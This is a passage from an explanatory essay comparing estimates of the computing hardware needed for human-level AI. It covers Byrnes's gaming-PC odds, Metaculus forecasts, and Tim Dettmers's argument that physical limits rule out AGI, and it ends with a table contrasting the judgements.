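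Memory is a harder problem. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, and many home computers in 1995 had no more than that. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for a mind to manage with so little stored knowledge, and that a 286 is too slow to make up for it by working things out as needed. Landauer's estimate of what a person retains over a lifetime is the lowest in the table of memory estimates, and even that is about eight times the 286's limit. A 1995 hard disk could hold that much, so the claim isn't strictly impossible, but the program would spend much of its time waiting for the disk.

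*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* tries to estimate the minimum hardware needed for human-level intelligence. It treats it as nearly certain that a Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, is too small, because a 20,000-word vocabulary wouldn't fit without compression. It also argues that IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could probably have run a superintelligence. Watson had 16 terabytes of memory and did 80 trillion operations per second, so if six terabytes is enough, machines with enough memory have existed for at least 15 years. The main evidence for the Watson claim is that it could have trained LaMDA, a Google chatbot from 2022, in under a year, but LaMDA was far less capable than a skilled adult.

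Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 could do science at von Neumann's level and think at human speed. He assumes that people have had about three years to improve the method since it became widely known. He allows less time if AI helps with the work, and more if only a few people know the method.

He puts the probability at 85 percent for a gaming PC bought in 2033, with the program allowed to run at a fifth of human speed. The extra decade of hardware progress and the lower speed together raise his estimate by only ten points. So he worries more that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, or that he has overlooked something entirely, than that the computer will be too slow by a factor of five or ten.

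Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, expect a much larger machine. When Byrnes wrote, 108 of them had a median of 3e17 FLOP/s, which he considered too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude. Metaculus's 2019 question about how much computing power it will take to match human mental ability later had a median of 1.6e17 from 126 forecasters, with the middle half of forecasts between 3.5e14 and 5.4e19. In raw speed, the low end is about four gaming PCs, the median is an eighth of a Vera Rubin rack, and the high end is about 40 racks. Only 18 more forecasters had joined since Byrnes wrote, so the small fall in the median is little evidence of what the field has learned from newer models.

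### Dettmers's case that physics rules it out

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that people who expect general AI forget that computers are physical. He is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who is known for his work on quantisation, so he knows the hardware well. He argues that arithmetic keeps getting cheaper but moving data to where a chip needs it doesn't. In his view, graphics chips stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and later gains came from one-off changes, such as faster memory and numbers with fewer bits, which are nearly used up. He says each further step in ability takes exponentially more resources, and without better chips companies have to pay for the whole increase. He expected scaling to keep bringing improvements for one more year, maybe two.

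He had made a similar forecast before. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* quotes his prediction that computers had perhaps two orders of magnitude left to gain and would hit hard physical limits "within a couple of years", far short of the brain.

A year after the 2025 essay, the evidence is mixed. The essay is right that much of the recent gain comes from using fewer bits. The Vera Rubin rack does nearly three times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8, and developers can't halve the bits many more times. But each accelerator in the rack reads its memory at about 19 terabytes per second, roughly six times as fast as a 2022 H100, and the essay describes memory as the most limiting part. The essay predicted some further gains in memory, and faster chips also cost more, so the increase in speed doesn't settle its claim about performance per dollar.

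Spending on computing has grown as steeply as he said it must. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to about $640 billion a year. It is hard to imagine any company paying that much.

However, the plateau he thought he could see at the end of 2025 did not arrive. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revised an earlier forecast that progress would be slower in 2026 than in 2025, predicting instead that it would be faster. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October, and GPT-6 Astra achieved a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

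Dan Fu of Together AI, which sells computing for AI, replied to Dettmers in the company's *Research POV* (2025). He says developers leave most of the capacity of current chips unused and could gain another order of magnitude by designing software and hardware together. His company profits if people believe this, but he is plainly right about chips that serve a single user, because their arithmetic units can be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

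Even if chips never improved again, today's chips might still be powerful enough for human-level intelligence. To show that they aren't, Dettmers needs his further claim that the transformer is close to physically optimal, so that better software can't do much. He may be right about how efficiently the transformer moves information around a chip. But it needs tens of thousands of times as many words as a person to learn a language and the knowledge that comes with it, and he doesn't show that physics requires this.

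His conclusion also depends on his definition of general AI, which includes physical work. He expects robots to stay limited because data from the physical world costs too much to collect. He is more optimistic about office work, and wrote in January 2026 that agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text.

### Why the judgements are so far apart

| Judgement | What the machine must do | Software | Hardware |
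|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Everything people do, including movement | Efficient programs, largely learned | 1e14 operations/s and 100 TB |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transform the world | Neural networks with steadily improving methods | 1e16 FLOP/s to run |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Think as well as a person | The best that people could ever write | A 1995 home computer |
| Byrnes, 2023 | Science at von Neumann's level | A brain-like method after about three years of improvement | One gaming PC (75 percent) |
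| Metaculus | Match human mental ability | Whatever exists five years after the first success | 1.6e17 FLOP/s (median) |
| Dettmers, 2025 | All human work, including physical work | Close to today's | More than anyone will be able to build |

Definitions of human-level vary widely, and under some of them it may never be clear whether AI has reached that level. Another reader of Alexander's reassessment remarked that AI is already so much better than people at some things, and so much worse at others, that the two may never be roughly equal. But differing definitions can't explain most of the spread in the forecasts. Byrnes's definition requires more ability than Metaculus's, yet he expects it to need about a thousandth of the computing power.

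Yudkowsky's figure and the Metaculus figure differ by a factor of about a billion, and their assumptions about software and timing explain more of that gap. Yudkowsky's figure is for a home computer after centuries of improvement, while the Metaculus question allows five years, so they could both be right.

Byrnes suggests that the lower standard may be a reason for the higher Metaculus figure. He is confident that matching von Neumann will take new ideas, which he expects to make AI far more efficient. Passing the Metaculus test might not take new ideas, because a very large language model with a few additions could be enough. AI would then pass the Metaculus test first, using less efficient software that needs a bigger machine.
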